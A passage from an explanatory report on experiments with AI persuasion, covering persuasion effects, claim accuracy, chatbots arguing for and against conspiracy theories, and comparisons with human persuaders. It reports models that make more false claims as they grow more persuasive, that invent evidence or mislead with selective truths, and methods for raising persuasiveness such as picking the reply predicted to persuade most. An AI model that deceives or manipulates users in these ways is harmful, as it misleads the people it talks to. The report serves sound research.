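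That does not fully answer the referee who raised the issue, because people who dislike talking to AI might leave both groups at the same rate, and the study would then describe only those who don't mind it. The software saved only complete conversations, so the researchers could not tell when people had left. If the models would have had no effect on the people who left, the American gap would fall from 2.9 points to 2.7. In Canada, where 1,530 of the 1,694 people who completed the first questions finished, it would fall from 10.0 to 9.1. Dropout is therefore a minor worry in these experiments, but it would be a serious one in a study that had lost a third of its participants. Another referee asked for a flow diagram with the number of people at each stage, and the researchers added one for each experiment. Readers can't estimate the effect of dropout this way if a paper gives only the number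 who finished.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly. Sources disagree about what the participants knew. Nature Asia's press summary of the study (2025) said they were aware that the AI would try to persuade them. According to the supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how people and AI interact, then revealed in a debriefing that the AI had been instructed to persuade them. The supplement is the better source because it sets out the procedure itself.

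Calling the AI neutral makes the purpose harder to guess, but it may also have strengthened the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment on economic misconceptions, found that a model persuades people less when they see it as politically biased. A campaign chatbot that had to disclose its affiliation might therefore be less persuasive than the ones in the study.

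The restricted models are an indirect check on how many participants were simply trying to please the researchers. People who talked to a model that had to avoid facts answered the same questions and had the same reasons to guess what the researchers wanted, yet the gap was only 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. If politeness explained most of the effect, most of it should have remained when the model avoided facts, though politeness could still explain some of it. Few news stories mention what researchers told participants, so a reader usually has to look for the exact wording in the methods section or the supplement.

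Finally, one referee objected that survey volunteers may be easier to persuade than ordinary voters, and the authors agreed that volunteers might show larger effects. In an exploratory analysis, they found larger effects among people who trusted AI more and smaller ones among people more involved in politics. An effect measured in a sample that is unusually trusting of AI would therefore be smaller in a more typical population. Papers usually name the survey platform and describe the sample, but the abstract may refer only to "voters".

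### One result among many

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. For the American experiment, including the follow-up survey, Lin and colleagues list 179 tests across three outcomes. If none of the effects were real, we would still expect about nine of those tests to come out significant.

A referee asked the authors to correct for this. They first replied that they saw no need, because they had preregistered only one or two main outcomes for each experiment. After a second request they added q-values, which estimate the share of false alarms among all results at least as strong as a given one. Every result held up except one comparison, between strong opponents and strong supporters of the psychedelics proposal, and the authors deleted the sentence that relied on it.

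The referee also believed that the correction would make the effects smaller. The authors pointed out that it changes how confident one can be in an effect, not the effect's estimated size. But a paper or press release that highlights the largest of many subgroup results will still tend to exaggerate, because the largest result is often partly luck. This is most likely with small subgroups. The 14.8-point effect on strong opponents of legalisation comes from 99 people, with a confidence interval of 6.0 to 23.7.

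### Cheaper substitutes

Because proper experiments are expensive, some researchers ask people how persuasive they find a message instead of measuring whether it persuades them. Messages that people rate as more persuasive often do persuade them more, but Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people like a message more did not necessarily change their attitudes. So if readers rate a model's arguments as more persuasive than a human's, that is weak evidence that the model would change more minds.

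An even cheaper method is to replace the people being persuaded with language models. A researcher might tell one model to play a 55-year-old who opposes a petrol tax, have another argue with it, and record the first model's ratings. Thousands of these conversations cost less than a modest survey, and no real person has to hear a harmful argument. The method is useful only if the simulated person's ratings change as a real person's would.

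*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) uses a system called PersuasionTrace, which records what people report believing throughout a conversation, not only at the start and end, and compares the pattern with that of simulated persuadees. Ordinary language models playing a person scored 64 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference.

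Moore then built a different kind of persuadee, based on a Bayesian network. This is a set of linked beliefs, each with a probability, and a message changes the probabilities by a fixed rule. Suppose a simulated voter is 70% sure that the petrol tax would cost her £300 a year, or odds of 7 to 3. She sees evidence that would be twice as likely to turn up if she were wrong as if she were right. The odds become 7 to 6, so she is about 54% sure, and any belief that depends on the cost changes as well. This persuadee scored 81, about the same as the human reference.

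That score makes the Bayesian persuadee a promising tool for comparing drafts of a message before testing them on people. It does not show that the tool would predict the effect of a new argument on a new subject, let alone whether a patient would stop taking a medicine. A simulation would also have to predict people's intentions correctly, and these can stay the same when beliefs change, as in the climate experiment described earlier. If a developer trains a persuasive model against simulated people, the model may also learn whatever works on the simulation. Effects measured only on simulated persuadees are predictions that still need to be tested on people.

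### Questions to put to a reported effect

1. Which two groups does the number compare, and did the second one talk to a rival persuader or to none?
2. Does it cover everyone or a subgroup, how many people were in that subgroup, and did the researchers choose it before they saw the data?
3. Where on the scale did people start, and how far could they move?
4. If the effect is in standard deviations, which standard deviation did the researchers use, and what is the effect in points?
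5. How many people changed their choice, and how many changed it the other way?
6. How many people started the study, how many finished, and did one group lose more than the other?
7. What did the researchers tell participants about the persuader?
8. Were the persuadees people?

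## What makes a model persuasive, and whether it needs the truth

Ratings can measure whether a chatbot moved opinion but not why, and knowing why helps predict whether the effect will appear in another setting. An effect that depends on facts should carry over to a patient who spends twenty minutes asking about her medication, but less well to a help-desk worker who has half a minute to decide on a password reset. Knowing why also helps in choosing a safeguard, because requiring models to be accurate would hinder a chatbot that persuades by lying but not one that persuades by flattery.

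### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made the largest attempt to separate the causes of persuasiveness in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They ran the standard experiment with British adults, who talked to a persuasive model for nine minutes on average. The study covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The often-quoted sample of 76,977 is the number of responses, which came from 42,357 people because some took part more than once.

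The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model, along with its extra training, its instructions and how much it knew about the participant. Most differences in how persuasive the models were are therefore evidence about what makes a model persuasive.

| What changed | Extra persuasion | Starting from |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 points | 6.9 points |
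| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing in training (a projection) | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
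| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

The advantage of conversation contradicts an earlier finding by Argyle and colleagues that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the earlier work was smaller.

The second, third and fourth rows concern post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. The researchers tried two ways of using it to make models more persuasive. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from their first experiment, but this made no detectable difference to persuasiveness. In the second, they trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change the person's view. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the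 highest predicted effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that this second method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That rise is probably the source of their headline figure that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive. It made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards on a company's largest model don't prevent people from using this method on a small one. Testing the chatbot alone would also miss the gain, which came from choosing among its replies rather than changing the chatbot itself.

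Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much. But the models already differed considerably in persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers assume is the same size. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its post-training, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

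Size mattered less than these differences in training. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computation went with 1.6 points more persuasion, but the commercial models alone showed no reliable trend. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are several times its size by outside estimates. These models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a bigger model is more persuasive.

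Changing the prompt made the model up to 27% more persuasive. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The best of the seven alternatives told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two methods that human campaigners use did worse than the basic prompt: appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these methods may work better when humans use them, since people may find an AI less empathic.

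Giving models personal information made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's first rating and reasons, and others also received details such as age, gender and party, but no version added more than one point. Other research is divided. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises experiments in which messages tailored to personality or values did better than generic ones, and large studies in which tailoring added almost nothing. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. The type of experiment may explain some of the disagreement. In a live conversation, any chatbot can answer an objection the person has just typed, so the 0.4-point gain from personalisation measures only the value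 of knowing something about the person beforehand.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Several of these changes also affected the number of fact-checkable claims the model made per conversation, called claim density or information density. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight prompts, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among all the versions tested, and 75% among the commercial models. Later, an AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speed and message length.

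This evidence is less direct than the evidence in the table. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt about facts may also make the model write more or sound more certain.

To check the claims' accuracy, the researchers had one model extract 466,769 of them and another, with web search, score each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers assessed a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed closely with the model's. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which used the same procedure in August 2026, cautions that results from different dates may differ because the web has changed.

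Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which is a lenient test of accuracy. The more persuasive versions tended to do worse:

- The prompt to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than the older version's.
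- Picking the most persuasive replies lowered the open models' share by about 2 percentage points.
- Training on successful conversations, which had not made the open models more persuasive, raised their share by about 5 percentage points.

Oddly, prompting a model for high-quality facts makes it less factual. This may be because the model runs out of well-supported claims and goes on to make weaker ones.

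Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the most effective settings. It would move opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, for the average version. That is almost seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about sixteen accurate ones instead of about five.

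The false claims might have contributed to the persuasion, or they might only have been a side effect of the models saying more. The study's results tend to support the second explanation. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those that made more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it did not become more persuasive. But that was a weak test, because the prompt raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The study also could not compare a true conclusion with a false one, because its issues were political questions on which neither side is simply right.

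### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Most conspiracy theories are false, so they do allow that comparison. Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and give their evidence. For some participants, GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. The control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

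Belief, rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

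Psychologists had often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as a desire for certainty or for feeling unique, which would make facts almost useless against them. Costello and colleagues concluded that many believers will change their minds if the evidence is good enough and addresses their own reasons for believing. Later experiments support this. *Just the Facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants, and only the one in which the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence failed. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the method works even when people think the AI is human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended it to theories about current events.

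Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, disagrees that the results overturn the older explanation. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry. He thinks the need remains even when a belief weakens, and most participants still believed their theory afterwards.

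A bigger problem for the reassuring interpretation is that the chatbot argued against conspiracy theories in all of these experiments, so the position it defended was usually true. The experiments show that counterevidence works, but not whether invented evidence would have worked just as well.

### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

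In the first experiment, the researchers removed almost all of GPT-4o's safeguards. In the second, they used the standard version. Both experiments' prompts allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they used four newer models and again allowed invented evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
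|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82% |

The fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was prompted to raise it.

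In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the first experiment runs from 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 points in favour of promotion, so a large advantage for debunking is unlikely. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against them. They may have found the supporting arguments more agreeable, since they had chosen theories they already thought might be true.

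Telling the model to be accurate reduced the effect of promoting the theory by almost two-thirds and made little difference to debunking. In 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version. It could do this with true claims that mislead by omission, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately might find nothing wrong.

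The newer models changed beliefs more than GPT-4o did, in both directions, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much per conversation. Among the three that would promote the theories, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the 19-model study's suggestion that false claims don't in themselves make a model more persuasive.

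The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The effect of arguing for a theory was also easy to reverse. The researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second chatbot, which had the whole transcript, rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Few people outside a laboratory get such a prompt and thorough correction.

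Debunking a theory and arguing for it differed most clearly in how they changed what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could have been chance, and Gemini produced no clear change. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, an experiment that measured only private belief would overestimate how far a false claim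 would spread. But this experiment measured only what people said they would do, since nobody actually published a post.

An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, covered only the three GPT-4o experiments. It concluded that language models could promote falsehoods about as well as truths, although it already reported that the accuracy instruction helped. The July version added the fourth experiment, which provided evidence that some models resist promoting falsehoods and that people hesitate to share what they have come to believe. Its conclusion is more conditional as a result, and the new title includes the word "unless". Anyone who cites the January version for the claim that AI is equally good at promoting truth and lies leaves out a condition that the researchers now put first.

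The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic. If beliefs generally drifted by a point or two, one effect would look slightly too large and the other slightly too small, but the main result would not change. A greater limitation is that everyone started out unsure, so the results don't show that a chatbot could convince a firm sceptic that the moon landings were fake. The researchers also treat the third experiment as exploratory, since they did not preregister it separately.

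### Evidence, or what looks like evidence

In all these studies, people responded to arguments that contained specific claims. They may be responding to the evidence itself, in which case better-informed chatbots should make them better informed, and a liar should be at a disadvantage. Or they may be responding to anything that looks like evidence, which would give the advantage to whoever can produce the most of it.

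For average belief after a short conversation, the data fit the second interpretation better. GPT-4o moved people as far towards mostly false theories as away from them, although about a quarter of its claims in support of the theories were false. Costello and colleagues describe the process as "truth-blind" from the listener's side, because people cannot check a dozen claims mid-conversation. The *Just the Facts* result is compatible with this, because it shows that a chatbot needs to present evidence but not that the evidence must be true.

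The listeners in the third experiment were the same kind of people as before, so the advantage for true conclusions came from requiring the model to be accurate. A false conclusion usually has fewer true statements to support it, so a model that has to be accurate has less material to argue for one. The advantage lasts only while the requirement is in place, and a person who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

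Another approach is to warn listeners. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone may have prompted them to persuade or to present one side. The warning helped protect people against political persuasion by AI. But a general warning doesn't help anyone tell a true claim from a false one, so it might also make people less receptive to a chatbot that is right.

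It is unclear from the data what happens when people have time to check the claims, or hear a second chatbot argue the other side. Participants in these experiments also had nothing to lose by being wrong. A patient thinking of stopping her insulin has a strong reason to look things up, which might make her harder to mislead than a survey volunteer. That may not hold if she is frightened and the chatbot is telling her what she hopes to hear.

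## Choosing the comparison: adverts, ordinary people and experts

Comparing a persuasive chatbot with a neutral chat shows whether the chatbot changed people's views. But a campaign or charity usually already has adverts, volunteers or paid staff, so it needs to know whether the chatbot would persuade people better than they do.

### Adverts

An advert should be fairly easy to beat, because it can't respond to a viewer's objections. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video advert in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others chatted with one of four models that argued for the same policy, and a control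 group watched an unrelated video. The advert raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, 6.8 more than the advert.

Only the immigration result compares the chatbots with an advert directly. The experiment also covered the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advert. The researchers took the advert's effect from their earlier experiment instead. It was 9.7 points there, and 5.9 after they reweighted it to match the new participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so the reweighting increased their lead from 3.9 points to 7.7.

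Even that result compares a conversation with an advert, as well as a machine with a person. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, and participants also typed replies. The advert lasted no more than a minute. Chen and colleagues did not test human persuaders in the same chat format, so the chatbots' lead may come from conversation rather than from AI.

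The advert's effect is also a reason for caution, since it was more than 13 times as large as Nai and Vargiu's estimate of how much political advertising affects vote choices. Participants had to watch the video, and people probably hold weaker views on tuition rules than on presidential candidates. For the same reasons, a campaign should not expect 20 points from a chatbot in an election. The ratio between the two effects, about 1.5 to 1, might carry over to elections better than the effects themselves, but the experiment can't confirm that.

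In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people. Each model argued against the participant's existing view, following either a plain instruction to persuade or the prompt about facts and evidence that had worked best in the 19-model study.

| Model | Average effect | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
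| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

Claude had the largest average effect and Grok the smallest. The August ranking was similar, although Grok and GPT-4.1 were almost level. Each figure has a margin of error of several points. The order also depends on the prompt, since GPT-5 came first when the researchers simply told it to persuade. Anyone who calls one company's model the most persuasive should therefore say how they prompted it.

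This second experiment had no advert, because the August models had already been more persuasive than one. It also can't show whether the newer models were more persuasive than the older ones, because the participants and positions differed. The researchers' earlier experiment is better evidence of progress. In it, an older Claude model was not clearly more persuasive than an advert.

A chatbot that is only as persuasive as the alternative can still matter to a campaign if it is cheaper. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate from that earlier experiment that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

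### Ordinary people

To separate the effect of AI from the effect of conversation, researchers need a human persuader who can also reply. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned a bonus for correct answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded.

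Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was arguing for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human was arguing for 59.9% of the time. The software picked at random which answer the persuader argued for, so someone who ignored the chat would have agreed with the persuader about half the time. Measured from 50%, Claude's effect was about 17 points and the human effect about 10.

Claude was better than human persuaders at both helping people and misleading them. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. When the persuader argued for the right answer, it rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude. So people were misled even though they had money at stake. But the rules banned them from searching the web, as a careful person with something to lose probably would.

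Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Those who had rejected a human's false argument showed no such change. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that an experiment with a single conversation may overstate a chatbot's advantage when people use it repeatedly and catch it making false arguments.

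In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues compared another model, DeepSeek v3, with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the same types of question. DeepSeek did about 3 points better overall, which could have been chance, but it was clearly better than people at arguing for wrong answers.

Other studies had found that people did as well as models or better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the quiz and the experiments by Bai and colleagues. It averaged their results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average difference was 0.02 SD in the models' favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so models and humans were about equally persuasive on average.

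That average is a poor guide to any particular case. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance. The studies also differed in what they compared and measured. Almost half of the participants came from the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the human-written message was an advert. In two of the twelve comparisons, participants only rated how effective a message seemed.

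It also probably understates what current models can do. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven used a single written message, but conversation was clearly more persuasive than a message in the 19-model study.

The meta-analysis offers only weak evidence on whether a newer model or a conversational format increases persuasion. Neither the type of model nor the format made a reliable difference when the researchers looked at them separately. When they put model, format and subject into one analysis, conversation had a large advantage, but GPT-3 also came out ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that with only twelve results, the quirks of one study can easily look like a general pattern. Later experiments with stronger models provide better evidence that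 the average is out of date.

### Debaters and canvassers

In the largest of these, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give people the best possible chance of beating the models. They compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with increasingly skilled humans over three experiments on British policy issues.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
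|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 4 days' notice and about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 3 weeks' notice and 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
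| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The tournament had four rounds, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. Roughly the best tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, and the other human groups had to argue the same ones. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each skilled group could win up to £1,000.

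During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they did not become clearly more persuasive. Their effect rose by 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

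The table makes coaching look less useful than it may have been. The 4.1-point lead comes from an analysis that estimated the AI's effect separately in each experiment, while the other leads come from an analysis that pooled all three experiments. In the separate analysis, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, so the gap narrowed by about 2 points rather than the half point in the table.

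An average could hide a few very persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, still fell 4 points short of the AI. The estimation method pulls unusual results towards the group's average, which might hide an exceptional person who had held only a few conversations. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

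One of the AI's advantages was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. In the second experiment, the researchers limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Nobody who runs a chatbot has to slow it down, so the AI's lead is real wherever people will read what it sends. But the chat software probably slowed the humans more than their jobs would, because it stopped them from pasting in text and from typing before the other person had replied. A canvasser who texts voters can keep a file of prepared answers, and the gap might have been smaller if the humans could have used one.

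### Do more claims win arguments?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than humans mainly because it fits more fact-checkable claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer found a clear difference between AI and humans.

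The participants' own ratings are consistent with this explanation. Those who talked to the slowed AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower than those who talked to the fast one. The gap was only about half as large for how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt the AI understood them.

This is still not proof, because the researchers again did not assign the number of claims at random. They did randomly assign the limits on speed and length, so the experiment shows that one or both matter. But those limits could also have made the AI less persuasive by leaving less room for examples and explanations, or by giving the reader more time to think of objections.

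The coached debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 3 claims to 4.6. The slowed AI made 12. An increase from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. If every threefold increase added that much, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.5 points, but they tied. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or they may have persuaded people in some other way.

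The experiments by Chen and colleagues also suggest that telling a model to use more facts is not a reliable way to make it more persuasive. The information prompt made models cite more sources and numbers, but it did not make them more persuasive overall, and it roughly halved GPT-5's effect. In an exploratory analysis of 4,790 conversations, a model rated how heavily the chatbot relied on sources and numbers, and these ratings had almost no association with how much people changed their views. The ratings measure how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims there were, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other.

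Liu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that Claude sounded more certain. It used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of them won more often. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern but did not find it. Their AI used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Certainty might matter more in a quick quiz, where the persuader has little else to offer, than in a long policy discussion.

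If the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point a particular listener cares about, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. To test whether the number matters at all, researchers could have a model write messages of equal length, each with a randomly chosen number of claims.

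### "Superhuman persuasion"

Calling the AI superhuman is fair if the word means only that it beat every group of humans in these experiments. In a further experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI also raised more in small donations than canvassers did, although its lead in changing attitudes was much smaller months later. But "superhuman" suggests an ability that works on anyone in any setting, and the experiments were much narrower.

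All the conversations were typed, so canvassers, who usually work face to face, lost the advantages of using their voice and noticing when someone is losing interest. Debaters practise making speeches to judges, not chatting with one member of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better.

The results suggest that the format left people little room to show their skill. Elite debaters, who had competed for nearly nine years on average, were only about a point more persuasive than survey workers who had done well in the tournament. Persuasive skill may vary little between people in any setting, or a 14-minute typed chat may be a poor test of it.

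The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, who had agreed to take part for pay. A patient may follow her doctor's advice because the doctor has treated her for ten years. An AI that is more persuasive than an unknown debater may not be more persuasive than that doctor, and the experiments don't show how it would compare with a friend or relative.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and influencing large audiences, and calls a system "genuinely superhuman" only if it is meaningfully better than the most gifted humans, such as the best comedians and diplomats. He accepts that models outperform experts in experiments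 but gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world.

That is a reasonable warning against reading too much into a chat experiment, but a lack of visible effects could have several explanations. Models might be less persuasive outside the laboratory, few people may yet have used them at scale to persuade others, or their influence may be hard to see. Linch calls his view a best guess and holds it with moderate uncertainty.

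## From stated views to actions, and how long the change lasts

Nearly every result so far is a change in a rating or in an answer to a question. But a campaign wants votes, a charity wants money, and a health official wants to know whether people will skip a vaccination. Ratings are poor evidence about such actions because persuasive effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable, as *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and green behaviour, notes in its review of earlier research. A claim about what people will do therefore needs evidence of actual behaviour.

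### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues measured actions in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. In the treatment group, a model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant to sign, and was instructed to hide that aim. The control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and submitted the form.

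The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These figures measure a change in the probability of an act, which the formula for expected harm requires, rather than a change in a rating.

Signing takes little effort, though. The first experiment also had a more tedious task: participants could click the screen up to 100 times, earning 3p for the organisation with each click. The persuaded group made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. So the evidence is weakest for the act that took the most work, although the chatbot had asked participants to sign rather than to click.

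### What wins agreement and what wins signatures

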